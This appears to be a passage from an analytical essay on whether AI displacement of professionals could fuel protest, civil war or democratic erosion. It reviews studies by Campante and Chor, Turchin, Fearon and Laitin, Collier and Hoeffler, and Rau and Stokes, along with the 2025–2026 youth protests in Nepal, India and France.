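To find out whether disappointed educated people protest more elsewhere, Campante and Chor (2011), in *The People Want the Fall of the Regime*, used the World Values Survey, with almost 200,000 respondents in 84 countries. They predicted each person's place in the income distribution from education, age, sex, occupation, employment and other characteristics, and then calculated

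income shortfall = predicted income − actual income

This measure resembles the German measure of status discordance, but it is based on a person's own education rather than their childhood. People with more schooling were more likely to protest, and the link was stronger among those who earned less than predicted. This pattern held for demonstrations, strikes and occupying buildings, but not for signing petitions or discussing politics.

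The measure probably understates what a displaced professional has lost, because the prediction accounts for the person's current occupation. A law graduate who works in a café has a smaller shortfall than if she were compared with practising lawyers. The survey also gives partial credit to people who say they "might" protest, so it measures willingness as well as action.

Campante and Chor explain the pattern by the income people give up to protest. A junior lawyer who earns $400 a day gives up $400 to spend a day organising a demonstration. If she can find only café work at $120 a day, she gives up $120, and she is still good at writing, speaking and running meetings. Grievance matters too, but it cannot easily explain why earning less than predicted strengthens the link between education and protest but not between education and signing petitions, which takes little time. If they are right,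 income support would reduce protest among displaced professionals less than jobs would, because it leaves their time free.

They also studied whether these conditions lead to changes of leader. For each five-year window from 1990 to 2009, they recorded whether a country's chief executive changed, and compared each country with itself over time. A change was more likely when unemployment was high, especially where schooling had recently expanded. A rise in unemployment of about six percentage points was associated with a 36% increase in the probability of a change. About seven-tenths of that increase was linked to unemployment alone and three-tenths to its combination with schooling. The economists caution that these results do not establish a causal effect.

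Campante and Chor's measure of turnover includes leaders replaced in ordinary elections. Outside the Middle East, 19 countries had both high unemployment and large gains in schooling, and 13 of them changed leaders between 2005 and 2009. Only two of the eight Middle Eastern countries in the same position did, and one of those was Iraq, which was emerging from foreign occupation. The Middle Eastern countries scored 1.1 out of 10 for democracy on average, compared with 8.3 for the others. Campante and Chor suggest that voters in democracies released the pressure by removing their leaders, while in the Arab countries it built up until people revolted.

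That reading weakens the comparison between Arab youth and American lawyers, because the lawyers can vote a president out. Campante and Chor named Kazakhstan as the one country outside the Middle East with the same mix of schooling, unemployment and weak democracy, and said instability there would not surprise them. Deadly mass protests broke out there in January 2022, after fuel prices rose. Campante and Chor also warned about China if its economy failed to create enough jobs for graduates, but China has had no comparable uprising.

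### Education and armed conflict

Most research finds less political violence in countries that expanded education, which is evidence against the theory that a surplus of educated people is dangerous in itself. *Does Education Lead to Pacification?* (Østby, Urdal and Dupuy, 2018) reviewed 42 statistical studies published between 1996 and 2016. According to AERA's *Does More Education Stem Political Violence?* (2018), the review concluded that more education reduces most forms of armed conflict, at the primary, secondary and university levels. A lack of schooling among men was the strongest predictor of conflict.

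An earlier summary of 30 studies by Østby and Urdal (2017), in *Education and Conflict*, found that rapid growth in higher education is not a threat, but that educational inequality between ethnic or religious groups raises the risk of conflict. Such inequality could matter if AI hit some groups of professionals much harder than others, but the studies were not about job loss.

Terrorists are an exception to the general pattern, since they tend to have more education than average. Østby and colleagues suspect that this is because organisations with many volunteers can recruit the most capable. If so, education would help determine who carries out attacks without increasing the number of attacks.

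However, *Greed, grievance, or graduates?* cites research finding that education makes violence more likely, including a 2006 paper by Urdal himself, and argues that the effect depends on an ethnic group's political status. VoxEU's *books not bullets* calls the link between education and conflict notoriously difficult to study. One obvious obstacle to establishing causation is that war closes schools, which would make education seem to prevent more violence than it does.

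These findings can be consistent with Campante and Chor's. Rebel armies have mostly recruited in poor countries, where schooling gives young men something better to do than fight, but educated people who are out of work may be well suited to demonstrations and strikes. The reviews do not refute Turchin, because they mostly measure the average effect of education, whereas elite overproduction concerns education relative to jobs. But they are evidence against using the number of degrees as a warning sign, as he does when he cites the growing number of lawyers.

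### The 2010 forecast

In a 2010 letter to Nature, Turchin predicted that the next decade would probably bring growing instability to the United States and western Europe. He cited stagnant wages, inequality, too many graduates with advanced degrees and rising public debt. The forecast was bold because riots and demonstrations had been declining for decades in most of these countries.

Ten years later, Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, checked the forecast against an archive of political events. They counted peaceful anti-government demonstrations of at least 100 people, and riots, defined as violent clashes involving more than 100. Both increased about tenfold in the United States after 2010 and also rose in Britain, France, Italy and Spain. The data ended in 2018, before the protests over the killing of George Floyd in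 2020 and the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021.

Most of the increase was in peaceful protest. Demonstrations were five times as common as riots in the United States after 2010, whereas riots had dominated in the late 1960s. In Britain, riots were twice as common as demonstrations in the early 1980s, but by the 2010s demonstrations were far more common. The forecast was right that unrest would increase, but the unrest was milder than the revolutions and civil wars for which Goldstone designed the index.

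The forecast would clearly have failed if the number of protests had stayed flat or fallen, but it was otherwise hard to get wrong. It included no measure of instability and no size of increase. The researchers later chose to count demonstrations and riots, partly because revolutions are too rare in rich democracies to analyse. Counts in 2010 were also very low, so a modest number of events could produce a large proportional rise. Turchin told Time that crises typically last five to 15 years, which allows a wide margin around any predicted date.

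Turchin and Korotayev compared the archive with an independent record of American political violence and found similar broad trends. But the comparison covered only 1920 to 2010, ending just as the forecast period began, so it cannot show whether the sudden rise afterwards partly reflects changes in how the archive collected events.

A successful forecast also would not show that elite overproduction caused the instability. Turchin also believed that American violence peaks about every 50 years, as in 1870, 1920 and 1970. Turchin and Korotayev say this cycle is not part of structural-demographic theory, but anyone could have used it to forecast a peak around 2020 without data on elites.

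The five countries' similar timing also raises doubts, because slow national changes in wages, elites and debt would be unlikely to reach a turning point in all of them at once. The financial crisis of 2008 and the spread of social media affected all five at the same time, and either could have increased protest. Turchin and Korotayev had complete models only for the United States and Britain, and they accept that modern countries are too connected to count as independent tests.

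### Objections and replies

Critics can object that Turchin changes the meaning of "elite" to suit his argument. In his model of America before the Civil War, elites start as 1% of the urban population and grow mostly as artisans become manufacturers. In his modern data they are millionaires and candidates for Congress, and in his essay on AI they are people with advanced degrees. In 2025 he mentioned university degrees in general and even crowded airport lounges, according to Lichtenberg. Turchin would reply that "elite overproduction" covers several layers, including established elites, newcomers and aspirants. That makes sense as a description, but to predict unrest, researchers need a fixed group whose size they can measure beforehand.

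A further problem is that studying mainly societies that had crises can exaggerate how often pressure leads to one. For example, if pressure had built up before 20 crises and on 80 other occasions that passed quietly, a society under pressure would have only a one-in-five chance of a crisis. Turchin and Korotayev's list of about 20 cases consists mainly of revolutions, civil wars and state collapses, although it includes Britain's Chartist movement of the 1830s and 1840s, which did not end in revolution.

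According to Goldstone's review, about 75% of the past societies in which Turchin found the pattern ended in revolution, civil war or another violent breakdown. To know how far to trust that figure, we would need a complete list of periods when the index was high, including those that historians ignored because nothing happened. Turchin's group has begun to address this. *CRISES AVERTED*, by Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues, examines a few societies that faced the same pressures and escaped collapse through reform.

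Researchers can also fit a model to events they already know about. Turchin chose a five-year lag in his wage model so that its wages would stop growing when real ones did. He points out that the model also matched later ups and downs, which he had not chosen the lag to fit. Turchin and Korotayev accept that Goldstone's first tests were partly circular, but say that later studies used new data on other societies. They regard such "retrodiction" as normal in sciences that cannot run experiments, such as geology. This defence is fair if researchers settle their definitions before looking at each new case.

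Goldstone attributes some of the resistance to historians' distrust of grand theories after earlier ones failed, and to many historians' mistaken belief that this one ignores culture. He also admits that he is far from objective because he invented the original model.

American graduates do not fit the theory well. The underemployment rate of recent graduates was already close to 40% in the quiet period before 2010, so it cannot explain why protest was rare in 2005 and common in 2015. Turchin could answer that the number of frustrated graduates grew, or that they cause instability only when wages and state finances are also in trouble. Both answers are reasonable, but they mean that a country can have many disappointed graduates for a generation without a revolt.

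## When discontent turns into unrest, violence or democratic decline

Countries often have many disappointed graduates and no revolt. Discontent is far more common than mass unrest, which is far more common than revolution or civil war. Rich countries almost never have civil wars, however unequal they are. Their wealth protects them much less against elected leaders who weaken democracy, and that kind of decline is more common in unequal countries.

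### Why revolt is rare

Fearon and Laitin (2003), in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, looked for civil wars in 161 countries between 1945 and 1999, counting only those that killed at least 1,000 people. They found 122 new wars in 6,610 country-years (one country in one year), or fewer than two per 100. Suppose people had serious grievances in half of those country-years, and every war began in one of them. The risk of a new war in an aggrieved country would still be only

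122 ÷ 3,305 ≈ 3.7% a year

Anyone who predicted a war wherever people had grievances would be wrong about 96 times out of 100.

Protesters risk arrest, injury or damage to their careers, while everyone benefits if the protest succeeds, so many people who want change wait for others to go first. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) argues that people who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak. A minor event that makes the opposition look slightly larger can then lead many of them to oppose the government openly.

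For example, ten colleagues might all oppose the government. One will protest alone, two will join once they see two people protesting, and the other seven will join once they see 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 people respectively. Only one person protests. But if one of the two will join after seeing one protester, all ten end up protesting. Their grievances are the same in both cases, which helps to explain why revolutions take governments by surprise. In a democracy, where people can safely tell a pollster what they think, surveys should give more warning.

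### A sharp reversal after rising expectations

The political scientist James Davies argued in 1962 that revolution is most likely when a long period of rising expectations and living standards ends in a short, sharp reversal. He thought the danger came from the resulting gap between what people expect and what they get. His theory is known as the J-curve because living standards on a graph look like an upside-down J.

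Suppose a profession's pay starts at 100 and rises by 3% a year for 20 years, to about 181. Its members expect to earn 192 two years later, but AI cuts their pay by 10% a year, to 146. They now earn 24% less than they expected, although still 46% more than when they started. Workers whose pay had always been 100 would be poorer, but they would not be earning less than they expected.

On this theory, displaced professionals would be most dangerous just after a sudden collapse, whereas a slow decline in junior hiring would give students time to lower their expectations.

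Knutsen (2014), in *Income Growth and Revolutions*, tested the J-curve idea on 150 countries between 1919 and 2003. Revolutions were more frequent after J-curves, and also after what Gurr called decremental deprivation, but mainly because both patterns include an economic crisis. Low short-term growth made attempted and successful revolutions more likely, and the longer history of rising incomes added little.

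AI could put professionals through a J-curve, in which rising incomes are followed by a sharp fall, even while the economy booms. Anthropic's extreme scenario comes close to this: GDP is higher than it would be without AI, but pay in cognitive work is lower. Knutsen's results suggest that such a boom would be less dangerous than a recession. But they describe whole countries, so they cannot show what happens when one class becomes worse off while the rest of the country gets richer.

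An experiment in Pakistan suggests that such a fall could be especially resented. In face-to-face interviews in 2012 and 2013, researchers subtly changed how well off people felt, how much mobility they saw in society, or both. *Economic Development, Mobility, and Political Discontent* reports that political discontent often rose most when people felt that they were losing ground while others were moving up. Displaced lawyers could be in that position if manual workers' pay rose, as it does in the extreme scenario. However, the experiment measured opinions, not willingness to protest.

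### Organisation and opportunity

Resource-mobilisation theory explains revolt by what people are able to do, such as organise, raise money and find allies. *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War* (Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch, 2011) recounts how David Snyder and Charles Tilly made this case against theories of frustration in 1972. They argued that every society contains frustrated people, so frustration cannot explain why revolts happen in some places and not in others. Tilly doubted that "there is any general connection between collective violence and hardship".

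Later research on civil war took a similar approach. *Greed and grievance in civil war* (Collier and Hoeffler, 2004) compares rebellion to murder, which needs both motive and opportunity, and argues that motive is common but opportunity is rare. *Forecasting Political Instability* (2010) notes that Collier and Hoeffler's work and Fearon and Laitin's both echo resource-mobilisation theory, because they focus on the resources of states and rebels.

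The two theories make different predictions about displaced professionals:

| | J-curve | Resource mobilisation |
|---|---|---|
| When unrest is most likely | Soon after a sudden loss of jobs or pay | When professionals are organised and the government looks vulnerable |
| Which professions would act first | Those whose prospects fell furthest and fastest | Those with strong unions, associations or student groups |
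| Effect of a slow decline in hiring | Little, as expectations adjust | Could still lead to protest if groups have time to organise |

The 2023 screenwriters' strike fits resource mobilisation theory better, because the union called it before AI had replaced many writers. American programmers, who mostly lack unions, have not held a comparable strike despite the fall in junior hiring.

Resource mobilisation theory also suggests that professionals would be poorly suited to guerrilla warfare. Most civil wars since 1945 have been insurgencies, which Fearon and Laitin define as conflicts fought by small, lightly armed bands operating from rural bases. Rebels survive there partly because they know which villagers might inform on them, whereas people in cities can inform anonymously. Displaced professionals mostly live in cities, and their skills are more useful for demonstrations, lawsuits and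 election campaigns.

### Unrest, coups and social mobility

*Income Distribution, Political Instability, and Investment* (Alesina and Perotti, 1996) studied 71 countries between 1960 and 1985 and found that more unequal countries were less stable and that instability in turn reduced investment. The measures of instability in the 1995 working-paper version cover both more and less violent unrest.

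If Alesina and Perotti's findings and Knutsen's are correct, unrest could lead to more unrest, because it lowers investment, which slows growth, and slow growth makes revolution more likely. But the comparison dates from a time when many of the world's governments were dictatorships, so it is weaker evidence about rich democracies today.

Inequality can also affect coups and civil wars differently. Houle (2016), in *Why class inequality breeds coups but not civil wars*, argues that governments in unequal societies do less to organise their armies in ways that make coups difficult ("coup-proofing"), which leaves those armies better at fighting rebels. Inequality therefore creates more conflict but also makes rebellion harder, so its overall effect on civil war is unclear.

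*Social Mobility and Political Instability* (Houle, 2019) is the study that comes closest to testing the link between mobility and instability. Houle built a measure of social mobility for more than 100 countries and found that those with low mobility were more likely to have riots, general strikes, anti-government demonstrations, assassinations, guerrilla wars, revolutions and civil wars. He argues that people may resent a lack of mobility even more than inequality, because it seems more unfair.

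*New Study Shows Political Unrest Often Starts With Lack of Upward Immobility* (Tyrrell and Kim, 2017), a commentary published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, reports that Houle found unrest mostly begins when people from poor families see little hope of rising, and that falling status among the wealthy carried no political risk. If this summary is accurate, his results support the fear that unrest will follow if AI closes off routes into the professions, but not the fear that the children of lawyers will revolt when they lose status.

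Countries with low mobility also tend to differ from others in wealth and government, either of which could cause unrest. And a cross-country measure might count downward moves by professionals' children as an improvement in *relative* mobility.

In theory, high social mobility does not always stabilize a democracy. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2018), in *Social Mobility and Stability of Democracy*, build a model in which people's political preferences depend on the positions they expect to hold later. For example, a professional who expects to become poorer may want poorer people to have more say, while one who expects to become rich may want them to have less. So whether mobility makes people support democracy depends on whether they expect to move up or down.

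### Civil war

Collier and Hoeffler divided the years from 1960 to 1999 into five-year periods for 161 countries. A civil war broke out in 78 of the 1,167 periods with data. The table compares average conditions in those 78 periods with average conditions in the rest.

| | Periods without a new civil war | Periods with a new civil war |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient for income | 0.406 | 0.410 |
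| GDP per person | $4,219 | $1,645 |
| Annual growth over the previous five years | 1.7% | −0.2% |
| Boys in secondary school | 44% | 30% |
| Democracy score (0 to 10) | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Had a war since 1945 | 19% | 54% |

Inequality was almost identical, while income, growth and schooling were very different. These averages do not adjust for other differences between countries, but economic conditions also explained much more than the measures most obviously related to grievance in Collier and Hoeffler's statistical models. Collier and Hoeffler accept that low income could itself be a grievance as well as a sign that recruits are cheap.

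Fearon and Laitin also found that the Gini coefficient had no significant effect. Their inequality data were poor and covered just 108 countries, so they claim only that there is no powerful relationship. Income had a large effect. Over a decade, an otherwise typical country had a 17.7% chance of a new civil war if it was poorer than 90% of countries, 10.7% at the median income, and less than 1% if it was richer than 90%. They describe the richest fifth of countries as practically immune to civil war.

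Cederman and colleagues think that such studies measured the wrong kind of inequality. Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch, in *Square Pegs in Round Holes*, make the same objection to the Gini coefficient, which can't show whether an ethnic group is poor or shut out of power. People usually fight as members of a group, so the 2011 study compared the wealth of whole ethnic groups, using maps of where they lived and of economic output between 1991 and 2005. It measured inequality as

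[log(group's GDP per person ÷ country's average GDP per person)]²

Squaring treats rich and poor groups alike. In Yugoslavia in 1990, both the relatively rich Slovenes and the relatively poor Albanians of Kosovo scored high. In the main model, the measure has a coefficient of 1.73. For a group with half the average income, or twice the average, the odds of war were therefore

e^(1.73 × (log 0.5)²) ≈ 2.3

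times as high as for an otherwise similar group at the average. Exclusion from national government roughly tripled the odds. Both estimates rest on only 42 outbreaks of war.

In most rich countries, displaced professionals come from many ethnic groups. AI could hurt one group more than others, but if that group was richer than average, losing income would move it towards the average, which lowers the risk in this formula. So neither kind of inequality gives much reason to expect AI to cause civil war in a rich democracy.

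### Democratic decline

Democracies have recently declined less often through coups than through elected leaders who intimidate the press, weaken the courts, ignore the legislature and undermine trust in elections. Political scientists call this democratic erosion. Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, identified 23 episodes in 22 countries between 1995 and 2020, lasting nine years on average. They counted a country as eroding only if voters and civil society became less able to hold the government to account, and courts and legislatures did too.

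Their simplest model, which covers 92 countries, uses only the Gini coefficient after taxes and benefits, on a scale from 0 to 100:

log-odds of erosion = −4.934 + 0.067 × Gini

The predicted chance of being in a period of democratic erosion in any given year is 4% at Sweden's Gini of 26.4 and about 8.5% at the American Gini of 38.4. For South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data, it is 31%. If AI raised the American Gini by five points, the predicted chance would rise to about 11.6%, or roughly three more years of erosion per century. The chance that erosion *starts* in a given year is much lower, at 1.2%, based on 23 starts in about 1,900 country-years.

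Several checks make the link more credible. It held in more than 100 versions of the model, including one that compared each country with itself over time. It also remained after adjusting for polarisation, which Rau and Stokes think is one way inequality leads to erosion. Given one country-year with erosion and one without, a model that uses only polarisation and the year correctly identifies the one with erosion 83% of the time. Adding the Gini coefficient raises this to 88%.

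Wealth inequality predicted democratic erosion slightly better than income inequality did, and the share of wealth held by the richest 1% predicted it best. In the IMF's model of Britain, AI mainly widens wealth gaps, so the main political risk from AI might come from concentrated wealth, even if few professionals lost their jobs.

The evidence is still a correlation based on 23 episodes of democratic erosion, and experts judge which countries count as eroding. Schechtl (2025) calls the research on inequality and erosion inconclusive, partly because most of it compares countries and looks at income instead of wealth. Rau and Stokes think erosion is unlikely to cause the inequality. In Bolivia and Ecuador, incomes became more equal under the left-wing presidents who weakened democracy.

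Democracy can erode without mass unrest if voters elect a leader who wants more power and distrust courts and legislatures enough to let that leader weaken them. Discontented professionals could contribute by voting for such a leader or by not voting. The German estimates in an earlier section suggest that their votes alone would change a result only in a close election.

### What protects rich democracies

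Conditions that prevent armed revolt do not always prevent erosion.

| Possible protection | Against coups, revolution and civil war | Against erosion by elected leaders |
|---|---|---|
| High income | Strong against civil war | Weak, and absent in some models |
| A capable state | Probably strong, though researchers mostly infer it from income | No reliable effect |
| Elections | No clear effect on civil war among countries with similar incomes | Little, since the leaders responsible win elections |
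| A long history of democracy | Strong against coups | No sign of any |
| An older population | Possible, but the evidence is uncertain | Rau and Stokes did not test it |

**Income and the state.** Fearon and Laitin think income prevents civil war mainly because rich states have better police, armies and local government. These can stop a small band of rebels, but an elected president who erodes democracy already controls them. That may be why Rau and Stokes found that a capable bureaucracy did not reliably protect democracy, although they warn that their measure is crude. Knutsen found that high income reduced the chance of a *successful* revolution more in democracies than in dictatorships.

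**Elections.** Campante and Chor also found that pressure for democracy tended to increase after schooling expanded and the economy weakened. Graduate discontent could therefore help make a dictatorship more democratic. In an established democracy, it could lead voters to remove an unpopular government without a revolt, or to elect one that weakens the courts.

Democratic erosion can also raise the risk of violence. In Fearon and Laitin's data, governments that mixed democratic and autocratic features had about 81% higher odds of a new civil war than full autocracies. But wealth should still reduce the risk in a rich country that became less democratic.

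**Age.** Young men make up most rebel armies, so an older population should be more peaceful. Fearon and Laitin found that countries with more men aged 15 to 24 had more civil wars, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance. Poor countries also tend to have young populations, which makes the effects of age and poverty hard to separate. Ageing could also make elections a weaker outlet for the young graduates whose jobs AI has affected most, because older voters can outvote them.

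### The youth protests of 2025 and 2026

Young people brought down a government in Nepal in 2025 and forced out a minister in India in 2026. French pupils were also protesting that autumn. Lichtenberg attributes the three movements to different causes.

| Country | Trigger | Main grievance | Role of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal, September 2025 | The government banned 26 social media platforms | Politicians' children showing off their wealth online | Youth unemployment of about 21% was part of the background |
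| India, from May 2026 | The chief justice compared certain activists and unemployed young people to "cockroaches" | Leaks of national exams, including the one for would-be doctors | The exams control access to professional work |
| France, from September 2026 | Pupils walked out at the start of the school year | Teacher shortages, crowded classes and the university admissions platform, Parcoursup | Indirect, through access to university |

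In Nepal, protesters set fire to government buildings and politicians' homes within days of the ban. At least 76 people died, and Prime Minister K.P. Sharma Oli resigned. Kuran's theory fits this sequence well, since a single decision seems to have exposed anger that had been building. The J-curve fits less well, because high youth unemployment is not the same as a sharp reversal. Nepal is a poor country, so its experience is a weak guide to what would happen in Germany or the United States.

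India's movement comes closest to Turchin's theory of too many aspirants for too few positions. It began when Abhijeet Dipke, a 30-year-old Boston University graduate, responded to the chief justice by joking that all the cockroaches should come together. The joke became the Cockroach Janta Party, a parody of the governing BJP, and then a protest movement. Education Minister Dharmendra Pradhan resigned in July.

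The protesters complained mainly that the competition was rigged, not that there were too few posts. If AI cuts the number of professional jobs, each remaining one will matter more, and evidence of cheating could cause even more anger.

AI had no documented part in the Nepalese or Indian protests, and the French pupils' complaints were about schools and admissions. These protests therefore do not show that AI displacement causes unrest, but they do show that young people can organise quickly against an unfair advantage, even when the trigger has little to do with jobs. Only Nepal's government fell, though India's lost a minister.

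### When professionals win reform

Displaced professionals could also get some of what they want through ordinary politics. Jedlička criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The feedback loops in these scenarios only make things worse. He argues that in practice people interpret what is happening to them, form coalitions and resist, which can slow or redirect a technology. His argument is theoretical, and he uses historical comparisons to illustrate it, not to prove it.

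Professionals have several tools that factory workers mostly lacked. Lawyers can challenge employers and governments in court, and professional bodies can press for rules that require a qualified person to check or sign AI's work. According to resource-mobilisation theory, organised groups will use such channels when they have a realistic chance of success, because these take less effort and carry less risk than rioting. The screenwriters' contract is a small example of success.

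Reform could still leave many people out. A rule that a qualified accountant must sign every audit protects existing accountants, but it does not make firms hire trainees. Such protection could make a profession both calmer and harder to enter. Older professionals might keep their jobs while new graduates still failed to get in, and customers would pay more.

Winning reform does not guarantee that democracy is safe either. Presidents Evo Morales of Bolivia and Rafael Correa of Ecuador weakened democratic institutions while incomes became more equal. Rau and Stokes note that right-wing leaders who weaken democracy, such as Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Narendra Modi in India, have also favoured more generous spending than rival right-wing parties. Displaced professionals might therefore get jobs or income support from a government that also weakens the courts they would need to challenge it.
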